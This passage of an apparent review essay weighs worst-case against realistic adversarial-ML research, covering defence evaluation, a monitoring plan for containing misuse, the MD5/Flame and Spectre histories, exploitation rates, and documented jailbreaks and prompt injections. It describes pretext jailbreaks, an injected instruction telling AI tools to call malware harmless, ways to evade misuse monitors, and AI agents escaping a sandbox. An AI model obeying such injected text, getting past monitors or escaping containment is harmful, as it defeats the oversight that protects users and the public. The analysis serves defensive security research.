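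This argument assumes that defences are slow to find and that researchers can guess roughly which attacks are coming. Image classification supports the first assumption, since Carlini saw very limited progress after ten years of work. The spam case is a reason to be cautious about the second assumption.

The main objection is that reacting can work just as well. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, model a company that divides a fixed security budget among the steps an intruder might take. The attacker sees the division and chooses a route. The company then learns which steps the attacker used and can move its budget before the next attack. They measure the attacker's return as

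$$\mathrm{ROA}(a,d)=\frac{\text{payoff}(a)}{\sum_{e\in a} d(e)/w(e)}$$

where a is the route, d(e) is the budget spent on defending step e, and w(e) is how hard that step is to defend. In one example, an intruder has to break into a web server to reach a valuable database behind it. If the company splits its budget evenly between the two, the attacker's return is 1. If it spends everything on the web server, the return rises to 5. If it spends everything on the database, the attacker can raid the web server for nothing, so the return has no limit.

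A reactive company starts without knowing the attack routes and gradually moves money towards the steps that attackers use. Barth and colleagues prove that, over enough rounds, it can keep the attacker's return as close as it likes to what the best fixed defence would allow, even if that defence was designed with full knowledge of the system. It also wastes no money on attacks that never happen. Although *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) recommends anticipating attacks, it includes a footnote saying that reacting can compete in certain abstract models.

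Barth and colleagues' result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the company can see the attacks and move its budget freely. Credit card theft fits these conditions quite well, but a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon does not, because society may not get a chance to improve its defenses afterward.

The model also assumes that money spent on a step makes the step harder straight away. This is reasonable for a company that can hire consultants to fix its website, but a company that finds attackers using adversarial examples against its classifier can't buy a reliable defence if nobody has invented one. So the result is a better argument against companies preparing for every possible attack than against researchers looking for missing defences. Waiting looks sensible when a fix is quick and the damage is limited, as when a developer blocks a newly published jailbreak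 that produces mild insults.

### Finding out whether a defence works at all

When an attack fails, either the defence stopped it or the attacker carried it out badly. Carlini's talk describes a badly executed attack on a defence published at a leading computer security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%, although the attack was supposed to lower it. He reversed the direction of the search by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

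Carlini and colleagues regard tests against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum. A defence that withstands someone with full access to the model should also withstand someone without it, but the reverse doesn't follow. Weak testing has remained a problem with language models. Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

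*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise found that adaptive attacks were far more effective than static ones. It also compared two kinds of attack on successive versions of the same model. One makes a single attempt to persuade the model, and the other tries many variations and builds on the promising ones.

| Attack | Success against Fable 5 | Success against Fable 5.1 |
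|---|---|---|
| Single attempt at persuasion | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search through many variations | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A tester who used only persuasion on Fable 5 would have measured less than a tenth of the search's success rate. The two attacks gave similar results on Fable 5.1, so testers can't correct a weak test by multiplying its result by a standard factor.

Using the weaker attack alongside the strong one gave a clearer picture of what had changed. Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of the adversarial prompts and Fable 5 answered 56.1%, which explains much of the change in the search results. Among answered prompts, the search succeeded 12.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.7% against Fable 5. The gap under persuasion remained even among answered prompts, and the study treats that gap as the real loss of robustness.

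The main objection, which Apruzzese and colleagues share, is that a defence can fail a strong test and still be useful against more common attackers. Herley points out that if a defender had to block every attack, doing almost everything would be no better than doing nothing, and nearly every security measure would be worthless on its own. Two billion internet users also cannot each have a persistent attacker, because there are far fewer than two billion attackers.

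Defenders can report how a system performs against attackers of different strengths. Carlini and colleagues already ask researchers to plot attack success against the size of the change the attacker may make. Plotting it against the attacker's spending would be more useful to a company. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences to check whether the original tests were adequate. They accept that even when an attack succeeds, some versions of the technique may still improve robustness.

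### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, objects to security advice in general on the grounds that nobody can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require finding a system that is secure without the measure. Although a breach shows that a system is insecure, nothing we observe can show that it is secure, because a breach may still happen. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even this doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one.

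As a result, new information can add measures to the list of necessary defences but can never remove one. If someone with 100 accounts follows the advice to use a different password for each, and the passwords are reasonably strong, they have to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

The prediction that stronger attackers are coming can't be refuted unless it has a time limit, and it usually has none. Herley also notes that no observation can refute an assumption about what attackers can do, whereas an assumption about what they can't do fails as soon as one of them does it. The strong-attacker assumption is of the first kind. Specifying "a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't make it testable, because people can always say that the attackers so far were not motivated enough. The sceptics' claim that real attackers don't compute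 gradients is easier to test, since one documented case would refute it.

The sceptics have a related problem, however, because they treat a lack of incidents as evidence of safety. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) discusses how AI agents escaped in July 2026 from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) that OpenAI had tested. The escape proved the sandbox unsafe, but no finite number of tests could have proved it safe. The paper observes that mathematicians who fail to find a proof don't conclude that none exists, yet defenders take a clean record as evidence that there is no way in.

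Advocates of worst-case research can best respond to Herley's objection by making narrower claims, because it does not apply to claims that a defence is sufficient. If researchers say that their defence stops anyone who may change each colour value by up to 8 steps, one successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside the stated limits may be important but does not break the defence, because its designers never claimed to stop it. Individual results in this field are therefore easier to test than most security advice. Herley's objection still applies to the claim that companies need such a defence.

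Herley also suggests testing claims of that kind by stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. This can be hard, because lifeboats make no difference unless the ship sinks, and attackers who find one route blocked may already have an easier one. If one user in a million falls victim each year, a study may have to follow millions of people for several years. But some predictions can be tested. A proponent of strong-attacker tests could predict that, of two chatbots with similar users, the one that does better in adaptive tests will suffer fewer successful jailbreaks over the next year. If it didn't, that would be evidence that the tests measure the wrong thing.

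Others accept that nobody can prove a system secure, just as nobody can prove a scientific theory true. In *Towards a Science of Trust*, Pavlovic (2015) argues that every security claim has a lifetime, as every cryptographic key does. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) recommends repeatedly finding a way to attack a protected system, then repairing both the system and the method that failed to protect it. One of his examples is seL4, the core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Researchers had proved that it kept information confidential, but four years later the Spectre attack got around that guarantee by inferring secrets from small differences in running time, which the proof had not covered.

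Böhme's cycle describes well how attack research progresses, and it gives researchers a reason to look beyond their current threat models. But it doesn't solve Herley's problem, because each round only adds to the list of things to defend against.

Herley thinks wasted security effort is more tolerable when most of it comes at the start, as in analysing a cryptographic method, than when it recurs, as with passwords. Research on an attacker who never arrives wastes the researchers' time once, but a company that gives up accuracy to stop the same attacker leaves its users with a less accurate model for as long as it is in service.

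## The case for expecting strong attackers but changing the research

Some researchers accept that capable attackers will come but think much of today's work is poor preparation for them. In the usual image tests, the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power but can make only changes that people can barely see. An attacker with more money and skill would have no obvious reason to stay within that limit.

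Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for an attacker who would keep to the rules of the small-change test. They judged that well over fifty recent papers on defences used these rules, often while claiming to improve security. Ian Goodfellow, one of the group, had helped to introduce the test, so the criticism came from inside the field.

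### Who would need an invisible change

They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a real product or service to match each description.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The input must look identical to a given original | No convincing example |
| The input must keep the content of a given original | Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
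| The input must not arouse suspicion | A banned person in disguise walks past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| The input must carry a certain kind of content | A spammer sends an advert, or a malware writer sends a program that still does its damage |
| None | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind if the pirate crops the picture or films a television screen, so the pirate can make large, obvious changes to the video. A spammer has no original message to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety sometimes helps, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't manage an invisible change can try a visible one.

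The examples in other papers also fail this test. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could stick a subtle computed pattern on it, but could also knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it only ensures that a person will check the photograph, whereas a retractable cover would defeat both the camera and the person. This argument doesn't depend on attackers being weak, because even a state with its own AI laboratory could use these simpler methods.

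The researchers then tested whether a defence against small changes helps against larger ones. They used a model from Mądry and colleagues that classifies handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within its stated limit on the size of changes. When they altered only the background of each image, the model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed a median of six attempts to cause an error and used no information about the model's weights, design or training data. Both attacks exceeded the limit, but people could still read the digits, so an attacker who only had to preserve the content would have succeeded easily.

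Carlini and colleagues might reply that resisting small changes is still a necessary step. That may be right, but training a model to resist them can make another attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' ten-category network less accurate on unaltered images, so this attacker would need about eight tries on average instead of 21.

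Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here. He thought that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. With a single calculation, an attacker can almost always find an error in an undefended image classifier. His view seems right for an attacker who needs a particular mistake at a particular moment, since eight random tries would produce some error but probably not a useful one. Goodfellow wanted designers to estimate how often attackers will appear and choose a model accordingly. In one comparison, which assumed that attackers keep to the limit, a robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

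Gilmer and colleagues want every paper that claims a security purpose to base its threat model on at least one real system. They leave room for hypothetical future threats but prefer attacks that people already carry out. They also suggest starting with unskilled attackers who make random visible changes, because a defence that fails against them will fail against an expert with the same freedom. Researchers could train a model on some kinds of change and test it on others, which seems especially useful in preparing for future attackers, since nobody knows which changes they will make. Researchers could also keep studying invisible changes to understand how models learn, without claiming a security purpose.

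### Realistic problems or measurable ones

Nicholas Carlini made a similar appeal in his 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, where he asks whether an attack contains new ideas, targets a real system and assumes a realistic threat model. He suggests content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets, because they would force researchers to drop their usual assumptions. Someone attacking a malware detector can send it almost no queries and doesn't know which features of a file it measures. He also says "I don't care if a defense is robust", as long as researchers learn something new from it. This is a sensible standard for work on attackers who are still a long way off, since most of today's defences will be out of date by the time those attackers arrive, but understanding why a defence failed may still be useful.

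Rando, Carlini and colleagues are less sure that realism is always the right choice. They accept both real-world security and scientific understanding as reasons for research, but they want researchers to state which one each paper pursues. A paper about security can show that people can manipulate a chatbot into causing clear and immediate harm, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For a paper about understanding, they recommend a narrow, formal problem, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length. They argue that if the field can't solve carefully limited problems, it is unlikely to solve open-ended ones.

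*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) became more pessimistic in its 2026 version, which is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The newer version says recent models may be harder to attack than earlier ones, but it describes this as progress on average-case failures. It reports barely any progress in the worst case, since attackers can still get harmful output from most models.

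Schwinn and colleagues think that automated attacks on language models are weak mainly because the search methods are poor, and that researchers can improve these methods without first agreeing on what counts as harm. For example, an attack could aim to make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general.

Another of their proposals is to train a model to hide a key and reveal it only in response to a secret input. The designers know that such an input exists, so if an attack fails to find it, they know the attack was inadequate. When an attack fails on an ordinary chatbot, they can't tell whether the attack was inadequate or there was no jailbreak to find. However, a secret input may be harder to find than a jailbreak, because many inputs can jailbreak a model and perhaps only one reveals the key.

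They also want academics to spend less time breaking the newest commercial models and more time on open ones, because companies change their models without notice, which makes experiments impossible to repeat. Even models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, remain vulnerable. Shared leaderboards would make results comparable, and companies could keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

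Schwinn and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. Simplified tests leave out the rest of the system that real attackers face, including filters and checks on user behaviour. People have found that simple rewordings of a request could jailbreak most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had failed to reveal. AI also improves so quickly that the solution to a small problem may be obsolete before anyone can use it.

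The history of image classification is another reason for caution. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the small-change test as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would apply more widely. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions directly optimised the score on that test and did not seem to help against other attackers. Simple problems are probably better for developing attacks than defences. A better method of searching for inputs should be useful whatever the attacker's goal, but a defence can do well on a simple test by relying on the features that make it simple. It would make sense to develop search methods on simple problems and then use them to test defences in realistic systems.

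### More attack papers than defence papers

Another complaint is that researchers earn more credit for breaking systems than for protecting them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance was larger among papers from security conferences and journals, with 189 on attacks and 90 on defences. Papers from AI venues were nearly balanced, at 332 and 297. A further set of general surveys averaged 2.15 attack papers for each defence paper.

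The main count depends heavily on which reviews it includes. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Without it, the citation counts are close to even, at 615 for attacks and 558 for defences before removing duplicates. If we instead leave out a review of certified robustness, which covers mathematical guarantees of robustness, attacks lead by 768 to 401.

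Zhang's explanation of the imbalance is more persuasive than the numbers. Researchers can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, and without making those models less useful. Academics can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but a working defence may require new hardware or years of maintenance. Companies also have little reason to publish the defences they use, so the public record may make defences look rarer than they are.

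One objection is that researchers have to understand attacks before they can stop them. Zhang replies that they already understand attacks quite well in areas such as adversarial examples, and that the gap between attack and defence widened from 2017 to 2022 as the field grew. Zhang wants more realistic tests of defences and more support for deploying them, but does not say which changes to incentives would achieve this. Publishing more defence papers would probably do little good on its own, because many published defences have failed under adaptive attacks. Zhang thinks the main shortage may be of people who can turn existing ideas into working protection.

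### Building around a weak model

A company can protect a system without making its model robust. Evtimov and colleagues recommend borrowing from ordinary computer security, where engineers already cope with unpredictable bugs and with programs too large for anyone to understand fully. They add that machine learning has its own difficulties, because a defender often can't tell whether an odd input is an attack or just something new.

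One approach is to require extra evidence that the attacker would have to fake separately. The iPhone's face unlock checks the shape of a face as well as its picture. Another is to limit what the model may do. A voice assistant can alert its owner whenever it receives a command, so that a hidden command doesn't go unnoticed. An AI agent that needs the user's approval before sending an email can't quietly leak files by email, even if a prompt injection succeeds. A company can also limit the attacker's chances to practise. A social media site that bans people the first time they upload a prohibited image makes it much harder to search for an image that its filter misses.

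Self-driving cars show why it helps to plan for failure. Gilmer and colleagues point out that wind can blow down a stop sign and that some junctions never had one, so designers have to make the car safe even when it fails to detect a sign. The same precautions help when somebody tampers with the sign, and the designers don't need to predict how.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by FAR.AI, recommends this approach for advanced AI and calls it fault tolerance. FAR.AI considered robustness important because many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on helper models that the main model might learn to fool. It still preferred fault tolerance as a subject for new research, because almost a decade of extensive work on robustness had produced modest progress, while few people had worked on designs that remain safe when a component fails. FAR.AI thought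 such designs were plausibly achievable, but that the idea needed more work.

It also estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI became powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they would solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never would. Its standard for a solution was low, requiring only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe. These figures imply an 80% chance that people would have to manage transformative AI while attackers could still exploit it catastrophically. The estimates are only guesses, but even someone who doubled the 20% would have a good reason to work on fault tolerance.

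*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that robustness research will get much more funding once a large part of the economy depends on AI, and that AI systems may do some of the research. Both could make the problem easier to solve later, though the essay notes that attackers would benefit from better AI too.

Rando and colleagues accept that layers of protection have helped users, but they object to relying on them. As a system becomes more complicated and secretive, outsiders can no longer test it properly, and they cite past cases where shutting researchers out led to serious breaches. A company may then believe that its layers are independent when one trick defeats them all. This is a good argument for giving outside testers access to the whole system, but it doesn't show that a single robust model would be safer.

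### Can a company contain misuse without a robust model?

In 2023, Aidan O'Gara, a supporter of robustness research, discussed with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research how this would work for a dangerous model. O'Gara worried that chatbots would eventually help terrorists make biological weapons, and he wanted models that would reliably refuse. He thought robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10% of the work of researchers focused on AI safety, and he did not say it was the best choice for any particular person. He mainly wanted it to count as a legitimate part of a field he expected to grow to thousands of people.

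The reply became Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. It agrees that robustness would help considerably, but argues that a company selling access to a model could manage catastrophic misuse even if the model were no more robust than those of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It assumes that would-be terrorists are not leading experts and would need at least hundreds of answers from the model.

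The company would remove the dangerous biology from its main model's training data. Customers who needed that knowledge would use a separate, more expensive service and have to show identification, such as a passport. Several monitoring models would check each exchange, some seeing only the question and others only the answer, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught seeking a weapon or attempting a jailbreak, and would report suspected terrorists to the FBI. It could also watch jailbreaking forums and quickly retrain its monitors when a new method appeared.

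The monitors don't have to be very good, because the attacker has to get past them many times. If they catch each dangerous query with probability q, and the attacker needs n queries, the chance of catching the attacker is

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

In Redwood Research's example, q is 5% and n is 100, which gives 99.4%. The same formula shows how much depends on the number of queries:

| Queries the attacker needs | Monitors catch 1% of them | Monitors catch 5% | Monitors catch 20% |
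|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Even a 99.4% chance of stopping each attacker before they complete 100 queries may not be enough if many people try. With 200 separate attackers, the chance that at least one completes all 100 queries is about 70%. Redwood Research suggests that if the FBI had more than three open investigations, the company should close the service or make its checks much stricter.

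Cybercrime needs different treatment from weapons because a company probably can't remove hacking ability from its main model and may be unable to check every customer's identity. But a single criminal query does much less damage. Redwood Research guesses that a company could keep the damage below $100 million by limiting criminal queries to about 100,000, so its monitoring could be less reliable than for weapons.

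O'Gara answered that the monitors are machine-learning models too, and that the company would need more human reviewers if attackers could fool them. He estimated that if a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 queries, having people read them all at 15 seconds each would take 75 minutes. That would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15 an hour. If a monitor could reliably clear 99% of queries as safe, the cost would fall by 99%. Redwood Research's plan needs much less human review than reading every query, because people would read only the most suspicious 1% or fewer.

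The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both think robustness would make monitoring cheaper or better. The formula gives some idea of how much. A monitor that catches 20% of dangerous queries has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one in 23, while a monitor that catches 5% needs 100 queries to reach the same chance. Robustness research is therefore useful even to a company that follows the containment plan, though the company wouldn't have to wait for a breakthrough.

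### Where containment stops working

The formula holds only if every query is a separate chance to catch the attacker. If the attacker finds one jailbreak that gets past the main model and all the monitors, sending a hundred queries is no riskier than sending one. Redwood Research acknowledges that such a jailbreak would defeat the plan, and relies on bans to stop attackers from practising. The company could also choose monitors at random for each query. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret because it changes every time. But an attacker could still practise on a copy of the system built from open models, and Redwood Research wants the company's own testers to try this before the service opens.

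A commenter on the forum version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, argues that the plan will also weaken as models improve. If a model knows more than any human expert, a few answers might be enough to cause a disaster. States would also have more reason to attack such a model, because they couldn't get the same knowledge by hiring experts. The reply was that models might become this capable only after AI had already transformed the world, and that people could screen every request to a narrow tool, such as one that designs viruses. That reply is least convincing for a general model that many scientists use, because screening every request would be slow and expensive.

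Another commenter imagines a biology student whose legitimate work keeps triggering bans, so the student moves to a competitor with weaker checks. A company that adopts the plan alone might lose customers without making the public much safer, since attackers could move to the competitor too. Rules that apply to every company would solve this problem, and better monitors would also help by wrongly flagging fewer honest users.

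The plan fails completely once an attacker has the weights. It assumes that the company has made its model hard to steal and has not released it openly, as its author says in the discussion of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*. The company cannot ban or monitor someone who runs a copy on their own computers. A model that refuses reliably would not solve this either, because people can retrain an open model to cause harm, as O'Gara accepts. Models that resist retraining might help, but Rando and colleagues consider them harder to build and test than models that resist jailbreaks. Redwood Research instead recommends that companies not openly release models that make biological weapons much easier to build, at least until society has strong defences against such weapons, or unless other steps in making them remain difficult enough.

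## Whether criminals and states take up attacks that researchers publish

Bans and monitoring can't stop someone who has stolen a model, and the most likely thief is a state. It is harder to say whether a state or a criminal would make the effort to use the mathematical attacks that researchers study. Ordinary computer security has a longer record to check. Researchers in that field have published difficult attacks for decades, and some were later used in practice.

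### From published collisions to the Flame malware

MD5 is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 128 bits. Ron Rivest designed it in 1991, and it became a standard part of digital signatures. The signature is computed from the fingerprint, so if two files share a fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and a good hash function makes collisions practically impossible to find.

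Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first full MD5 collisions in 2004. Their two files had to be identical except for a stretch of random-looking data, which made them hard to use for harm. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed this restriction. Their method takes any two beginnings, such as those of a harmless certificate and a dangerous one, and computes extra data for each so that their MD5 fingerprints match. In 2008 Stevens and others used an improved version to forge a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers accept as proof that a website is genuine. According to CWI, the Dutch institute where Stevens worked, the forgery convinced Microsoft and various governments to disallow MD5 signatures from January 2009. The researchers released their code in June 2009, believing that the danger had passed.

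In May 2012 investigators discovered Flame, espionage malware that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Flame could spread to other computers on a local network disguised as a Windows update. Its makers had exploited a licensing service that Microsoft had overlooked, which still signed certificates using MD5. They got the service to sign an innocent-looking certificate with the same MD5 hash as one that could sign software. They apparently carried out this collision attack in February 2010. Malware experts were almost certain that a state was behind Flame, and the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that it was a joint American and Israeli project.

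Stevens at first assumed that Flame's makers had used his published code, but his forensic tool, which can detect a collision from only one of the two files, revealed an unpublished method. He said that its design required "world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed the attack in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, and found clear expertise but no techniques better than the public ones. They estimate that each collision took the equivalent of 2^49.3 runs of MD5's core calculation, or about 40,000 hours on one processor core. The public method needed 2^44.55 runs, about 27 times fewer. To finish each attempt in three days, the makers would have needed some 560 cores, which even an academic group might have.

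The case supports the forecast that capable attackers will use difficult mathematics when they need it, but gives less support to the idea that they wait for researchers to publish it. Flame's method was a variant of Wang's original attack, so Flame's makers built on published work, but they had probably started on their own version before Stevens released his code. Their computing power also seems to have been limited. A reviewer of the reconstruction pointed out that they wouldn't have needed a clever method if they could have run a general search, which would have taken about 48,000 times as much computation.

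The attackers may also have used a collision only because an easier method no longer worked on versions of Windows newer than Vista. Anybody with one of Microsoft's licence certificates could use it to attack Vista and earlier versions without a collision. This fits the argument that past incidents mostly reflect the defences of the time.

Research had given defenders better hash functions to move to, and the 2008 forgery gave them a reason to hurry. Flame succeeded because Microsoft missed one service. Defenders now also have replacements for codes that a future quantum computer could break. A company worried about attacks on its language model is in a worse position, because no robust model is available to replace it.

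### Spectre and Meltdown

Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors, in January 2018. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker can detect these traces by timing later operations and use them to work out secrets such as passwords.

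The Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected almost every computer, and many people expected criminals to use them at once. Within a month the testing organisation AV-Test had collected nearly 140 files related to them. Grooten (2018) reported in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre* that most were demonstrations rather than malware. The first public exploit that could do real damage appeared in 2021, according to The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online*. SecurityWeek traced it to a commercial testing tool rather than to criminals. The tool's makers had written the exploit in 2018, and the tool later leaked onto hacker forums. Four years after the disclosure, the security company Kaspersky still called the threat theoretical in *Spectre vulnerability* and said that nobody had confirmed media reports of real attacks.

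Researchers have continued to develop Spectre attacks, and the attacks have become more practical. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* describes an attack from ETH Zurich as the first realistic Spectre attack. It lets someone who rents space on a cloud server read the host's memory at 32 bytes per second. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (August 2026) reports an attack on a service that runs different customers' programs side by side. The attack leaked a login token 360 times as fast as a 2021 attack on the same service.

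Cloudflare had responded to the 2021 attack with a defence that isolates suspicious programs, which was as good as full separation in tests at the time. The new attack was adaptive. Because the defence acted only after a program finished a task, the researchers kept theirs running for hours. They also generated network traffic that hid the signal the defence relied on. Cloudflare has since strengthened the service, and says it found no sign of real exploitation in the previous three years. In September, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another variant, which targets software such as web browsers.

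After almost nine years, there is a great deal of research on these attacks and hardly any sign that anyone has used them. This could be partly because victims don't notice. The discoverers say on their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, that a victim probably can't detect an attack because it leaves no trace in ordinary log files. Attackers may also have stayed away because manufacturers quickly fixed the most practical versions.

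Kaspersky says this is because the attacks are rarely worth the effort. An attacker usually has to get malware onto a personal computer before using Spectre, and malware can steal data in much simpler ways. Cloud servers are a better target, because strangers' programs legitimately run on the same machine. The main difference from MD5 seems to be that a forged signature let Flame's makers do something on newer versions of Windows that they could not easily have done otherwise, while most Spectre attacks offered a slow way to read data that attackers could already get.

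Kaspersky cites a test in which turning on every Spectre protection in the Linux operating system slowed server programs by 25% on average. Herley warns about this kind of recurring burden, although a cloud company that holds many customers' secrets may still have been right to accept it.

### The base rate for software flaws

MD5 and Spectre are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often published attacks end up in use. The closest thing to a base rate comes from the security company VulnCheck, which compares CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, with a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 additions to that list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period. By mid-November, the number of flaws published that year had passed 100,000, and Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000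 CVEs*, reported that the share was still about 1.4%.

The share was steady in 2026 but had fallen from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. It fell because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number attackers exploited. In the first half of 2026, published flaws increased by 45% on the previous six months and newly exploited flaws by 10%. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after publication, so it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up. The 495 also include flaws from earlier years, so 1.4% is not quite the chance that a new flaw will be exploited.

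Somebody has to write code that exploits a flaw before attackers can use it. VulnCheck (2026) found such code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. It added 884 flaws to its exploited list that year, of which 47.7%, or about 420, dated from 2025. Even if all of these had public exploit code, attackers had used only about 4% of the 2025 flaws with such code. The share is probably higher among flaws with working code, because some of the public code, including some generated by AI tools, did not work.

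Attackers don't depend on published attacks. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Defenders learned of more than half of these flaws only because somebody was already exploiting them. So Flame's makers were not unusual in having a private method, and criminals can develop private methods too.

Attackers can move very quickly when a published flaw is easy to use. On 8 November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, and put vulnerable copies online as bait. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The batch included familiar programming errors that take little skill to exploit. Google's researchers see the same pattern more widely. Greig (2026), in *Google*,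 reports that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and that they attribute the increase to rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than a flood of previously unknown ones.

Without other information, the chance that a newly published attack will see real use is therefore a few per cent. Published attacks still deserve attention, because *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that exploitation is concentrated in a small group of flaws that do a lot of damage. An attack is clearly more likely to join that group if it is easy to use, and also if it reaches something valuable that is hard to reach in any other way. By these standards, prompt injection is a strong candidate, at least in its simple forms, while an attack that needs a model's weights and a computing cluster is a weak one unless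 the target is exceptional.

The comparison is limited because a patch usually removes a software flaw for good, while developers have not found a fix that stops all jailbreaks or all prompt injections. An attacker who learns either technique can therefore expect to keep using it.

### What attackers have done to AI systems

Apruzzese and colleagues found no gradient-based attacks in the incident reports they searched in 2022. Attackers have since become much more interested in AI systems, but they often ignore the model. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data, 28 were in AI products, such as tools for building agents. In one of these, LangFlow, intruders exploited ordinary software flaws to steal login details and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. An adversarial example would have been of little use for either purpose.

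People who attack models mostly do so by lying to them. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. The criminal had told the agent that the work was authorised security testing. Google reported in November 2025 that a hacker linked to China had got help from its Gemini model by claiming to be in a hacking contest, and that an Iranian group had posed as students. These jailbreaks took no knowledge of machine learning.

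The recorded prompt injections are equally simple. In June 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware sample containing a message telling any AI tool that examined the file to report it as harmless. The message did not work on the models Check Point tested. A month later the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 academic papers, asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. Researchers wrote these instructions, and they presumably had better access to the technical literature than most criminals, but they still used plain sentences in white or tiny type.

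None of these cases involved an input found by systematic search. This is consistent with the sceptics' view and with FAR.AI's success in using simple jailbreaks on a leading open model.

However, the record is biased towards attackers who are easy to catch. Anthropic and Google can see what people do on their own services, but nobody monitors a person who jailbreaks an open model at home. A company whose email agent follows hidden instructions may blame an ordinary mistake, particularly if the instructions look like nonsense. Investigators recognised Flame's collision attack as new only because Stevens had built a tool that could reconstruct it, and no comparable tool is in general use for attacks on language models.

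The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. Similar predictions about methods of attack would help test whether criminals and states take up published attacks. A defender of worst-case research might predict, for example, that investigators will document a computer-optimised prompt injection against a real company by a given date.

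### Two state operations

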